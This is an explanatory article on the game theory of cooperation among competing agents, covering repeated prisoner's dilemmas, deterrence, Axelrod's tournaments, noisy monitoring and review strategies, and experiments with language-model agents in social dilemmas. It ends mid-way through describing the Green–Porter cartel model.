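# Sustaining cooperation among competing agents: cooperative defaults, detection of defection and proportional response

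## Why self-interested agents defect, and what can make cooperation pay

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. One of its oldest problems is cooperation among agents who compete. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, a state, or a computer program acting for one of them. Agents with different owners and goals often face a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all are worse off if nobody cooperates. Fishing fleets that share a stock of fish are in this position. An agent defects when it benefits itself at its partners' expense instead of cooperating as expected. Researchers have asked since the 1950s how self-interested agents can keep cooperating, and the question now extends to programs built on large language models, which companies have begun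 to use for buying, selling and negotiating. Cooperation can also harm others, as when sellers jointly keep prices high and their customers pay more.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe energy-trading programs from several organisations that all draw on one reservoir or transmission line. Each withdrawal makes sense for the program that makes it, but together the withdrawals can exhaust the resource. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, simulated a similar problem with four language-model agents. Each agent managed one electricity user with spare power by day and unmet demand by night, and could draw on a shared reserve that refilled fastest when half full. In the harshest setting, the agents needed 11 kilowatt-hours a night from the reserve, which could renew at most 9.17. They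 could close the gap by switching off flexible demand or adding some of their daytime surplus to the reserve. They were instructed to keep their own service running and warned in the prompt that heavy use could shrink the reserve for everyone, but they were not asked to cooperate and could not communicate with one another.

In 29 of 30 runs, the agents effectively emptied the reserve within 24 rounds. More than 90% of the power they then had to take from the utility grid came in the second half of the run, so the agents that drained the reserve also bore the consequences. A calculation using the same rules showed that moderate use would have preserved the reserve. Selfishness may not be the whole explanation, since bad planning or a poor grasp of how the reserve renews would produce the same result, and the researchers say their design cannot separate these causes. Simpler games isolate the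 selfish incentive from the other two.

### A single round

The simplest is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Imagine two trading programs, one sending goods and the other sending payment, each able to send less than it promised. Four letters stand for what a player can receive: T for exploiting a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for being exploited. With the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 the game looks like this:

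| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting whatever B does, which makes defection a dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

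Any payoffs with T > R > P > S create this dilemma. Repeated play also requires that 2R exceed T + S (here, 6 > 5). Otherwise, as *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) explains, the players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating every round.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. It need not be good for any of the agents. In a single round, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. A player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

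Agents can fail to cooperate even when they want nearly the same thing. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give an example in which two AI agents jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower of the two. Each agent's score is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 for whichever agent chose the lower level (2 each in a tie). If both choose 7, each scores 9. But an agent that drops to 6 scores 10, after which the other does better by dropping to 5, and the undercutting continues until both choose zero. This is the only equilibrium, and each agent scores 2. A bonus of 4 is significant on a scale of 7, but with more quality levels the agents' goals can be arbitrarily close to identical and the undercutting still happens.

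Real players often depart from this logic. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cites analyses of many experiments in which people cooperated about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. He also had 25 language models play ten-round games with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. So the dilemma describes the pressure to defect, but we have to measure how far a particular player yields to it.

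### Groups

The public goods game extends the dilemma to larger groups. Each of n players receives an endowment e and decides how much of it to pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by r and divides it equally among all n, including those who paid nothing. A player who pays in c ends with

e − c + r × (total paid in) / n.

A player gets back r/n for each unit they pay in. When r is between 1 and n, contributing raises the group's total but leaves the contributor with less.

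Suppose four players have 10 units each, and contributions to a shared pot are doubled and split equally. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pot of 30 becomes 60 and each player receives 15, so the contributors end with 15 and the free-rider with 25. Average contributions fall between all and nothing here as well, and Affonso cites an average of 37.7% of the endowment.

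The electricity reserve is roughly this game in reverse, with users taking from a common stock instead of paying into it. Retaliation is harder to target in a group than in a pair. A player in a pair can answer a defector by defecting, but in the group of four, a contributor who answers by withholding 10 units takes 5 from the free-rider and also 5 from each of the two other contributors.

### When there may be another round

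So far we have assumed that the players never meet again. Suppose instead that after each round another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. δ can also stand for the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to this one, and the algebra is the same. The expected total number of rounds is two at δ = 1/2 and ten at δ = 0.9.

A player can now make its future behaviour depend on what the partner does. The harshest way is grim trigger: cooperate until the partner defects once, then defect forever. Suppose both players use it. A player who keeps cooperating collects R in every round, which is worth

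R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects collects T once and P ever after, worth T + δP / (1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when the first amount is no smaller than the second, and multiplying through by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the running payoffs this is 2/4, or 1/2. At δ = 0.9 cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At δ = 0.25 cooperation is worth 4 and defection about 5.3. Waiting to defect later doesn't change the result, because the player faces the same comparison in every round. Once somebody has triggered the threat, carrying it out is also in a player's own interest, since defecting is the best reply to a partner who will defect forever.

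No other punishment would lower the threshold. A player who defects every round gets at least 1 each round whatever the partner does, so a partner can inflict nothing worse than endless mutual defection. Below 1/2, no strategy can produce steady mutual cooperation in this game.

The threshold varies between games. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested users of their reserve would preserve it if they gave the next round a weight of 0.95, but drain it at 0.90. The calculation includes no retaliation, so the future matters only because users can't benefit from an empty reserve, and emptying it takes many rounds. The language-model agents behaved much like the calculated users with weights of 0.90 to 0.92, though the researchers do not claim to have measured how far ahead the models look.

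The argument works only if the players do not know when the game will end. If both know that round ten is the last, they both defect in it, because no later round remains in which to punish them. Their choices in round nine then cannot affect round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note that defection in every round is the only equilibrium when the number of rounds is fixed and known, but that experiments suggest players behave differently. One explanation they discuss is that if there is even a small chance that the partner would really reward cooperation, an ordinary player has reason to protect its reputation until near the end.

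Some language models fit that account closely. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds, compared with a typical 10% to 20% for people. Models also differ when the ending is uncertain. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes the usual test, in which the model is told in some sessions that the game continues with probability δ and in others that it lasts a fixed number of rounds. In the tournaments of *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), the chance that the game would stop after a round rose from 10% to 25% and then to 75%. At 75% (δ = 0.25), Google's Gemini defected unconditionally, as the theory recommends, while OpenAI's model cooperated unconditionally. A long future gives a self-interested agent a reason to cooperate, but evidently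 one cannot assume that a given agent will respond to it.

### The folk theorem and its price

The logic of grim trigger applies more generally. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved that if some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the single round, sufficiently patient players can sustain it in a repeated game by threatening to fall back on that equilibrium forever. Fudenberg and Maskin's version of the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew the basic result long before anyone published it, covers more outcomes. Each player has a floor, which is the payoff it can secure against the worst the others could do. If the players care enough about the future, any achievable combination of average payoffs above everyone's floor can arise in equilibrium. With three or more players, the proof needs an extra technical condition,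 which lets the group reward those who carry out a punishment.

The theorem shows that cooperation is possible among patient agents, but it gives no reason to expect it, because many other outcomes can also be equilibria. Suppose A defects in every second round while B always cooperates. A then averages 4 and B averages 1.5, which is still above B's floor of 1. Patient players can get stuck in this arrangement too, with B accepting it because refusal would bring permanent defection. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium at every value of δ, since a lone cooperator only loses if everyone else defects regardless of history.

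Conitzer and Oesterheld list further reasons for caution. Some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once, and repetition sustains little cooperation when the future matters little to the players. They also describe a model of players on a social network, in which news of a defection spreads from neighbour to neighbour and others then punish the defector. Gradual changes to the model's parameters caused the largest group able to sustain cooperation to drop abruptly from all the players to none.

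The threat of permanent retaliation is weakened because carrying it out also hurts the retaliator, who earns 1 point a round instead of 3. After a defection, both players would gain by agreeing to cooperate again, and a defector who foresees that agreement has much less to fear. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, found that in many games this prospect strictly limits the cooperation that players can sustain.

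### What it takes to deter

Grim trigger also assumes that the partner notices every defection. Dropping that assumption leads to a more useful rule, the deterrence condition:

chance of being caught × loss that follows ≥ gain from defecting.

In the running example, the gain from defecting is T − R, or 2. The loss that follows detection must be at least 4 if the partner notices half of all defections, and at least 20 if it notices one in ten.

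The grim trigger threshold is the special case in which detection is certain. The loss is then 2 points in every future round, worth 2δ / (1 − δ) today, which equals the 2-point gain from defecting when δ is 1/2. If the chance of detection is halved, the same loss has to reach 4, which requires δ of at least 2/3. Poor detection therefore rules out some cooperative relationships that better detection could sustain.

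The condition also shows that punishment need not last forever. In one of the older proofs that Fudenberg and Maskin review, the players punish a deviator only long enough to wipe out its gain and then return to cooperation. At δ = 0.9 and with certain detection, a defector loses about 3.4 points over two rounds of mutual defection, which is more than the 2 points it gained. With a detection chance of one half, three rounds suffice. Longer punishment isn't needed to deter a self-interested agent, and it makes both sides lose more points, even when the agent was punished by mistake.

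Wolitzky (2024), in the MIT lecture slides *Topics in Repeated Games*, asks how discounting, monitoring and the game itself jointly determine the prospects for cooperation. The deterrence condition separates this into parts that designers of agents, or of the rules they operate under, can work on. Better detection raises the chance of being caught. The response determines how much a defector loses, whether it is grim trigger, a milder strategy such as tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move), or a penalty from the whole group. Contracts, mediators and deposits change the payoffs directly. For example, a fine of more than 2 points for defecting, if it were certain to be imposed, would make cooperation the better choice even in a single round. Reid and colleagues judge that restraint without any of this support tends to fail, because agents that limit their use of a shared resource soon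 lose out to agents that do not.

An agent also needs a policy for acting before it has any evidence about its partner, and the deterrence condition does not provide one. With the same payoffs and the same δ, two patient players each get 3 every round if both open with grim trigger, but only 1 if both open by defecting because each expects the other to defect.

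## How to act towards a partner one does not yet know

When the future matters enough, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and two strangers can't tell in advance which one they will settle into. The first move strongly affects the outcome. If an agent opens by defecting, a tit-for-tat partner defects in the next round and a grim trigger partner defects in every later round. An agent that opens by cooperating risks getting nothing in that round while a defecting partner gets 5 points. That risk is worth taking if enough possible partners would reciprocate, and we can calculate how many are needed in the running example.

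### What a cooperative opening costs

Suppose an agent meets a random partner from a population in which a share p plays tit-for-tat and everyone else always defects. The agent can play either strategy itself. At δ = 0.9 it can expect these totals over the whole game:

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Agent always defects** | 14 | 10 |

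Two tit-for-tat players get 3 in each of ten expected rounds. A tit-for-tat player who meets a constant defector gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the nine expected rounds after it, while the defector gets 5 and then the same 9. Tit-for-tat is the better choice when

30p + 9(1 − p) > 14p + 10(1 − p),

which simplifies to p > 1/17. Opening cooperatively pays once more than one partner in 17 reciprocates.

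So small a share of reciprocators is enough because a cooperative opening loses only 1 point against a defector, the difference between P and S, and gains 16 against a reciprocator. Tit-for-tat loses nothing more to the defector after the first round. The loss is 1 point at any value of δ, but the gain shrinks as δ falls. At δ = 0.6, opening with cooperation earns 7.5 points with a reciprocator and 1.5 with a defector, while defecting earns 6.5 and 2.5. A cooperative opening then either gains or loses 1 point, so it is the better choice only if more than half of all partners reciprocate. At δ = 1/2 the gain disappears.

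Economists call this break-even share the basin of attraction of "always defect". *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) defines it with grim trigger instead of tit-for-tat, which gives the same four totals. A small basin means that cooperation is robust to strategic uncertainty, or not knowing which strategy the partner has chosen.

An agent could also try to have it both ways by defecting once and cooperating from then on. Against tit-for-tat at δ = 0.9 this earns 5, then 0, then 3 a round, for an expected total of 29.3, just short of the 30 it would get by cooperating from the start. Against grim trigger, the first defection ends cooperation for good. (At δ = 0.6 the late start earns 7.7 against tit-for-tat, slightly more than cooperating throughout, because tit-for-tat forgives after a single round.)

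The result depends heavily on the size of the first loss. If S were −10 instead of 0, an agent that opened cooperatively would lose 11 points with a defector and still gain 16 with a reciprocator, so cooperating first would be worthwhile only if more than 11 in 27 partners reciprocated. An agent in that position has good reason to begin with a small transaction. It should also expect a lower p where defectors can easily abandon a bad reputation and return as strangers.

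### Axelrod's tournaments

Real populations contain more than two strategies. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked game theorists to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. He received 14 entries and added one that chose at random. Every program played every other for 200 rounds, and the highest total score won. Tit-for-tat, a very simple program from Anatol Rapoport, came first. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries and used a random ending so that nobody could plan for the last round. Tit-for-tat won again, even though the entrants knew it had won the first tournament.

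In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod found more generally that "nice" programs, those that are never the first to defect, did better than the others. They took the top eight places in the first tournament. In the second, 14 of the top 15 programs were nice, as was only one of the bottom 15. Two nice programs that meet cooperate throughout and score 600 points each over 200 rounds. The other programs often used elaborate methods to gain a few extra points by defecting occasionally, but lost far more when their partners retaliated. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a match. It won overall because it did nearly as well as its partners in matches where both did well.

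Nice programs had to retaliate to succeed. Axelrod also ran an "ecological" version of the tournament, in which programs that scored well in one generation became more common in the next. Exploitative programs did well for a while by defecting against programs that cooperated without retaliating. As those programs disappeared, the exploiters declined too, and a handful of nice programs that did retaliate became the most common.

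The tournaments are better evidence for the advice not to defect first than for the claim that tit-for-tat is the best strategy. A program's score depends on which others enter. Axelrod worked out that a more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. When someone entered it in the second, it came 24th because other programs exploited its leniency. The scoring also mattered, since tit-for-tat would have scored nothing in a contest that counted matches won. Later simulations with noise, meaning errors in carrying out or observing a move, showed that one mistaken defection can set two tit-for-tat players retaliating against each other.

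More than half of the programs in the first tournament were nice, so opening with cooperation was usually met with cooperation. In a population of constant defectors, a lone reciprocator loses a point in the first round with each new partner and gains nothing in return. Axelrod found that a small cluster of reciprocators can still establish itself if its members meet each other often enough. At δ = 0.9, reciprocators earn 30 points from each other and 9 from defectors, while the defectors, who hardly ever meet a reciprocator, earn 10. The reciprocators therefore do better than the defectors if more than one in 21 of their encounters is with each other.

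### How people and learning algorithms begin

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) combines data from 15 papers, in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices. Participants played a series of games, so they could learn from one game to the next. The survey uses these data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game with a somewhat weaker temptation to defect than the running example. The second column below applies the break-even calculation to that game.

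| Continuation probability | Reciprocators needed | Cooperate in first game | In seventh game | In fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | no share is enough | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 6% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

People without experience cooperate in the first round about half the time or a little more, and the prospect of future rounds barely affects their choice. After 15 games, it affects their choice a great deal. This probably explains why experiments from the 1970s and 1980s, in which each person played a single repeated game per condition, found only a weak effect of δ.

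Cooperation is an equilibrium of this game whenever δ is at least 1/3, yet in the middle row, where δ = 0.5, the cooperation rate stays near one half however much practice people get. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that the existence of a cooperative equilibrium doesn't mean most people will cooperate. High rates emerge only when cooperation is very robust to strategic uncertainty, as it is in the bottom row. Two-thirds of the choices come from papers that one or both of them co-wrote, but they report that the main results also hold in the other papers.

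Kasberger and colleagues compared laboratory data on how often people cooperate with the behavior of programs that use Q-learning, a simple method of learning from payoffs. For each situation it might be in, a program keeps an estimate of the long-run payoff of cooperating and of defecting. It usually picks the action with the higher estimate, sometimes picks one at random, and adjusts the estimate after each result. For each of twelve combinations of δ and the reward for mutual cooperation, the researchers trained pairs of these programs together for up to a billion rounds and then measured how often they cooperated.

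With the standard settings, people cooperated more than the programs in all twelve conditions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was widest at δ = 0.75 with the middle reward, where people cooperated in about 60% of rounds and the programs in 0.35%, although by the break-even calculation cooperation would be the better choice once 27% of partners reciprocated. When the programs experimented much more during training, they cooperated slightly more than people did in the two conditions with the longest future and the higher rewards. People still cooperated more in most other conditions.

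Kasberger and colleagues suggest that people bring a lifetime of practice to the laboratory and can guess at a partner's intentions, while the programs start from nothing. A designer therefore needs more than a game that favours cooperation. A self-interested learner can fail to find cooperation that would benefit it greatly, because both learners have to try it at the same time and persist.

### Cooperation with and without conditions

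A cooperative default is a policy of cooperating with a partner until there is evidence of defection. It produces the same behaviour towards a cooperative partner as a policy of always cooperating, but gives a self-interested partner different incentives. At δ = 0.9, a partner facing tit-for-tat earns 30 by cooperating and 14 by constantly defecting, while constant defection against an agent that always cooperates earns 50.

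In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) simulated a public goods game in which AI agents replace some of the players. The remaining players, who stand for humans, each contribute with some probability, and those who earn more leave more copies of themselves in the next generation. In a group of five, contributing is in a player's own interest only when r, the factor that multiplies the pot, reaches 5.

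The first policy required all AI agents to contribute. This raised total contributions, but the other players began to cooperate at the same value of r as before, however many agents there were. This is because the agents' money reaches contributors and free-riders alike, so it does not change the difference in payoff between contributing and free-riding. Hintze and Adami then let players control the agents around them. Players evolved to make those agents contribute while keeping their own money.

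The third policy had the agents copy the player. Suppose two of the four others in a group do so. A player who contributes one unit then brings three units into the pot and gets back 3r/5, so contributing pays once r reaches 5/3. In general, if a share ρ of the other players copies, contributing pays when

r ≥ n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)),

where n is the size of the group. If everyone else copies, the dilemma disappears, since contributing pays whenever r is at least 1. The simulations matched the formula. They do flatter conditional cooperation somewhat, because the agents copy the player's disposition at once and without error, while a real agent has to watch a partner's moves and respond afterwards.

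People also exploit machines that they expect to cooperate. In *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), 346 students played single and repeated prisoner's dilemmas, some of them with an artificial agent acting on behalf of a human. The students cooperated less with artificial partners, although they expected those partners to cooperate. *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, a press release from LMU Munich, reports the same pattern in nine earlier experiments with nearly 2,000 people.

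This rules out the explanation that people defect on machines because they distrust them, so convincing people of an agent's good intentions may not make them cooperate more. In a single round, a selfish player defects whatever it expects its partner to do. People who cooperate with a human in that situation must therefore have some reason beyond the payoffs, and for many of them that reason seems weaker when the partner is a machine. The size of the effect varies between countries. In one comparison, participants in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, while participants in Japan treated the two alike and felt much the same about exploiting either.

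Repetition helps only in part. In another experiment with repeated games, bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when participants learned that their partner was a bot. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) varied the kind of algorithm people faced and found that the theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's behaviour better against an algorithm that maximised profit than against one that imitated humans. People seem to follow the theory more closely when they know their partner does.

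*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,152 participants talked with AI agents before playing a prisoner's dilemma with them. Each agent had one of three personas. One set out to help its partner, another cared only about its own payoff, and a "fair" one balanced its own interest against the common interest, with a slight preference for its own. The fair agents overcame people's reluctance to cooperate with machines. So an agent does not have to be selfless to win people's cooperation, though talking beforehand may have contributed to this result.

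### What language models do by default

A language model has a default even if nobody has chosen one for it. These defaults differ widely, as the spread of cooperation rates in Affonso's ten-round games shows. They also depend on the game, and recent models defected in the CoopEval benchmark's single-round games. But a cooperation rate alone does not show whether a model cooperates conditionally or follows a habit.

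Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, designed a test that can separate the two. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds a player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund ends up below 120, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p. If all six contribute an equal share of the target, 20 units, each is certain to keep the other 20. If nobody contributes, each can expect to keep 40(1 − p) on average. The group therefore does better by contributing when p is above one half and by keeping its money when p is below it. At p = 0 there is no catastrophe to prevent, so every contribution is wasted.

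Four of the five models contributed roughly the equal share at every positive level of risk. When the risk was zero, Claude Haiku 4.5 still gave 20.9 units on average, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave 20.0, Qwen3-235B gave 18.0 and Grok 4.20 gave 37.4, while GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing. Concern for others can't explain these contributions, since they helped nobody, and ignorance can't explain every case. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly when the researchers asked which strategy would earn more at a given risk, but then contributed the same amount anyway.

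The habit is partly due to the prompt, which in its basic version didn't tell the models what their goal was. When the researchers added that only the model's own payoff mattered, contributions at zero risk fell to almost nothing for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and to 4.8 units for Qwen3-235B, while Grok 4.20 hardly changed. Even with that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing the equal share at high risk.

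Huynh and colleagues also placed single models in groups with scripted partners. With five partners who never contributed, the group could not reach its target, yet Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 each contributed more than 11 units after failure was certain. (The game did not display the running total, so bad arithmetic may explain some of the waste in other cases, where the fund had already reached its target.) Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped contributing once the outcome was settled, so some models do react to their partners, if crudely. These differences would not be visible in a group of identical models. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but when one Qwen3-235B replaced a copy and stopped contributing in the last round, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games.

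More reasoning may not produce better defaults either. Huynh and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, free-rode more in public goods games. One would expect this from a system that solves the single-round game correctly.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) studied which dispositions survive when agents compete. He asked four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 25 each with an aggressive, a neutral and a cooperative attitude, and had the same provider's model turn them into code. In a simulation, successful attitudes then spread through populations of twelve agents until all twelve shared one. With three equal starting groups, the aggressive attitude would win a third of the runs by chance. It won between 2% and 27% of them across twelve combinations of model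 and prompt, and the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the twelve.

Starting conditions mattered much more when moves could go wrong. When eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and there were no errors, the aggressive attitude won 12% to 65% of runs, always less than its starting share of 67%. When each move had a 10% chance of flipping, it won 52% to 77%. The errors hurt cooperative agents because mistaken moves look like defections. Whether an agent should forgive them is a separate question.

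These results show how well the strategies do against one another, but not which attitude a model would adopt by itself, because the researcher assigned the attitudes. The quality of the aggressive strategies also depended on the prompt. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies, the aggressive attitude's share of wins from a majority start without errors rose from 12% to 59%. Zúñiga Bolívar found large differences between providers, but warns against attributing them to how each company trains its models, since each provider's model also wrote the code and the two Google models differed considerably. He also notes that a study with hundreds of agents and a different selection process found that newer models led to worse outcomes for society, so the cooperative advantage may not carry over to larger populations.

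All of this evidence comes from particular prompts, and results can depend heavily on how a prompt is laid out. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma to be strategic and maximise their payoff, and varied only the layout of that instruction. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of moves when the instruction was a plain paragraph and in 23.0% when it was a descriptive list. The largest difference between layouts was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

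Other changes to the prompt mattered less. Different framings of the game moved cooperation by at most 19.3 points. An earlier version of the same study, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found that moral language tended to raise cooperation. The format of the game history had a statistically significant effect only for GPT-5.2, where it moved cooperation by 6.2 points.

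The change in layout had a much smaller effect on GPT-5.2 when it played scripted opponents (27 points on average) than when it played a copy of itself (75 points). This is plausibly because two copies react to each other, so if both become slightly more willing to defect, they can end up in steady mutual defection. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the effect was smaller between copies than against scripted opponents. A developer who wants an agent to open cooperatively therefore has to test it with the exact prompt it will use and against partners that respond to what it does.

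## Telling defection from accident when actions are seen imperfectly

An agent with a cooperative default keeps cooperating until it has evidence of defection, but the evidence is often ambiguous. If a trading program pays for 100 units and counts 95 on arrival, its partner may have cheated, the carrier may have lost a crate, or its own scanner may have miscounted. Detection is therefore a statistical test, and it can fail in two ways. It can raise a false alarm by treating a cooperator as a defector, or it can miss a defection. With the same evidence, a test that flags defection more readily misses fewer defections but raises more false alarms. Reducing both errors requires more or better evidence.

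### How much one flag proves

Suppose 5% of actions are defections, and a monitoring program flags 90% of defections but also 10% of cooperative actions. Among 1,000 actions, it would flag 45 of the 50 defections and 95 of the 950 cooperative actions. Only 45 of the 140 flags, or 32%, would mark real defections. Most flags would be false alarms, even though the program classifies 90% of actions correctly, because cooperation is so much more common than defection.

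This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, which is easier to apply repeatedly with odds. Before any flag, the odds of defection are 1 to 19. A flag is nine times as likely after a defection as after cooperation, so it raises the odds to 9 to 19, a probability of 32%, as before. If 5% of agents defect every time and the others never do, a second flag against the same agent raises the odds to 81 to 19, or 81%, and a third raises the probability to 97%. A clean reading divides the odds by nine, so an agent with one flag and one clean reading is back at 5%.

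Multiplying the odds like this is valid only if the errors are independent. If a faulty scanner caused the first flag, it will probably cause a second one too, so the second flag adds little evidence. The calculation also requires that defectors defect persistently. If every agent defects in a random 5% of its actions, a second flag provides no evidence about the first, and each flagged action still has a 32% probability of being a defection.

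False alarms also weaken deterrence. A self-interested agent considers how much defecting adds to its risk of punishment, which here rises by 80 percentage points, from 10% to 90%. To deter a gain of 2 points, the punishment must therefore reduce the agent's payoff by at least 2.5 points. Severe punishments also make each false alarm more damaging. If two grim trigger players each misread 10% of cooperative moves, they have only a 12% chance of getting through ten rounds without one of them ending cooperation by mistake.

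When deterrence succeeds, a flagged action is less likely to be a defection. If defections fall from 5% of actions to 1%, that probability falls from 32% to 8%.

### Reviewing many rounds together

An agent that has time to wait can judge its partner on a long record. Over 100 rounds with a 10% error rate, a partner that always cooperates produces about 10 bad signals by chance. A partner that defects in a random fifth of the rounds produces about 26, of which 18 come from its 20 defections and 8 from errors in the other 80 rounds. If the agent punishes only when it counts more than 16 bad signals, it wrongly punishes the cooperator about 2% of the time and misses the defector about 1% of the time.

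A short record separates the two much less reliably. Over ten rounds, cooperators produce 1 bad signal on average and these defectors produce 2.6. Punishing at three or more would catch only half of these defectors and would also punish 7% of cooperators. The expected gap in bad signals grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but the typical chance variation grows only with the square root of that number.

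Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, applied this idea to a principal who hires an agent and can't observe its effort. The principal sees only success or failure each period, and more effort makes success more likely. In a single period, fixed pay gives the agent no reason to work, while pay that depends on success makes a cautious agent bear the risk of bad luck. When the relationship is repeated, the principal can offer fixed pay and use a "review strategy" instead:

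1. The principal pays the agreed amount throughout a review phase, whatever the results.
2. At the end it counts the successes. The agent passes if it has met a quota, which is the number expected from honest effort minus a margin of error.
3. If the agent passes, a new review begins. If it fails, both sides go back to the less efficient single-period arrangement for a fixed penalty phase, and then a new review begins.

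The agent also punishes the principal for failing to pay the agreed amount during a review. It then works only for its immediate reward until a penalty phase has passed.

The example above fits this scheme, with an expected 90 successes, a margin of 6 and a quota of 84. In Radner's construction, the margin grows faster than the square root of the review's length but more slowly than the length itself. If it grew in proportion to the length to the power 2/3, a review of 10,000 rounds would allow a margin of about 129. An honest agent would almost never fail, since its number of successes typically varies by only about 30, and the margin would shrink from 6% of the rounds to 1.3%. Radner proved that if both sides are patient enough, review strategies can bring their payoffs as close as they like to an efficient outcome that both prefer to the single-period arrangement.

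The need for patience is a serious limitation because a longer review delays the punishment. At δ = 0.99, a point lost 100 rounds from now counts for 0.37 of a point today. At δ = 0.9, it counts for almost nothing, and the relationship will usually end long before the first review is complete.

The agent can also adjust its behaviour to its score. If it has only 3 bad signals after 87 rounds, it can defect in all of the remaining 13 and still pass. If it already has 17 after 60 rounds, it is certain to fail, so it has no reason to cooperate in the remaining 40. Radner suggested giving the agent a share of the proceeds from successes above the quota, and making the penalty phase longer the further the agent falls short. He expected both changes to improve efficiency but did not know whether they would achieve the best possible result.

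Another solution is to hide the score, so that the agent never knows when it is safe to defect. *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) confirms that a principal who can commit to a rule can achieve more by keeping performance signals private. But the gain is small if the signals meet a condition on how well they distinguish between deviations. In that case, as the players become more patient, the remaining inefficiency shrinks at a similar rate with or without secrecy.

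All of this assumes that luck is independent from one round to the next. Radner notes that his analysis would not generally carry over if the agent learned something at the start that affected results throughout. An honest supplier stuck with an unreliable carrier would fail one review after another.

### Punishment when nobody has defected

If deterrence works perfectly, no one defects, so every flag is a false alarm. Agents still have to act on flags, because ignoring them would remove the deterrent. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out the consequences for a cartel, a group of firms that restrict output to keep prices high.

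In their model, several firms sell the same product. Each chooses its output in secret, and all of them see the market price, which depends on total output and on random changes in demand. A low price could mean that a firm has overproduced or that customers wanted less. The firms proceed as follows:

1. They agree on a restricted output for each firm and on a "trigger price".
2. As long as the price stays at or above the trigger, they keep to the restricted outputs.
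3. When the price falls below the trigger, they all switch to the larger outputs of the single-period equilibrium for a fixed number of periods, whatever happens to the price in the meantime.
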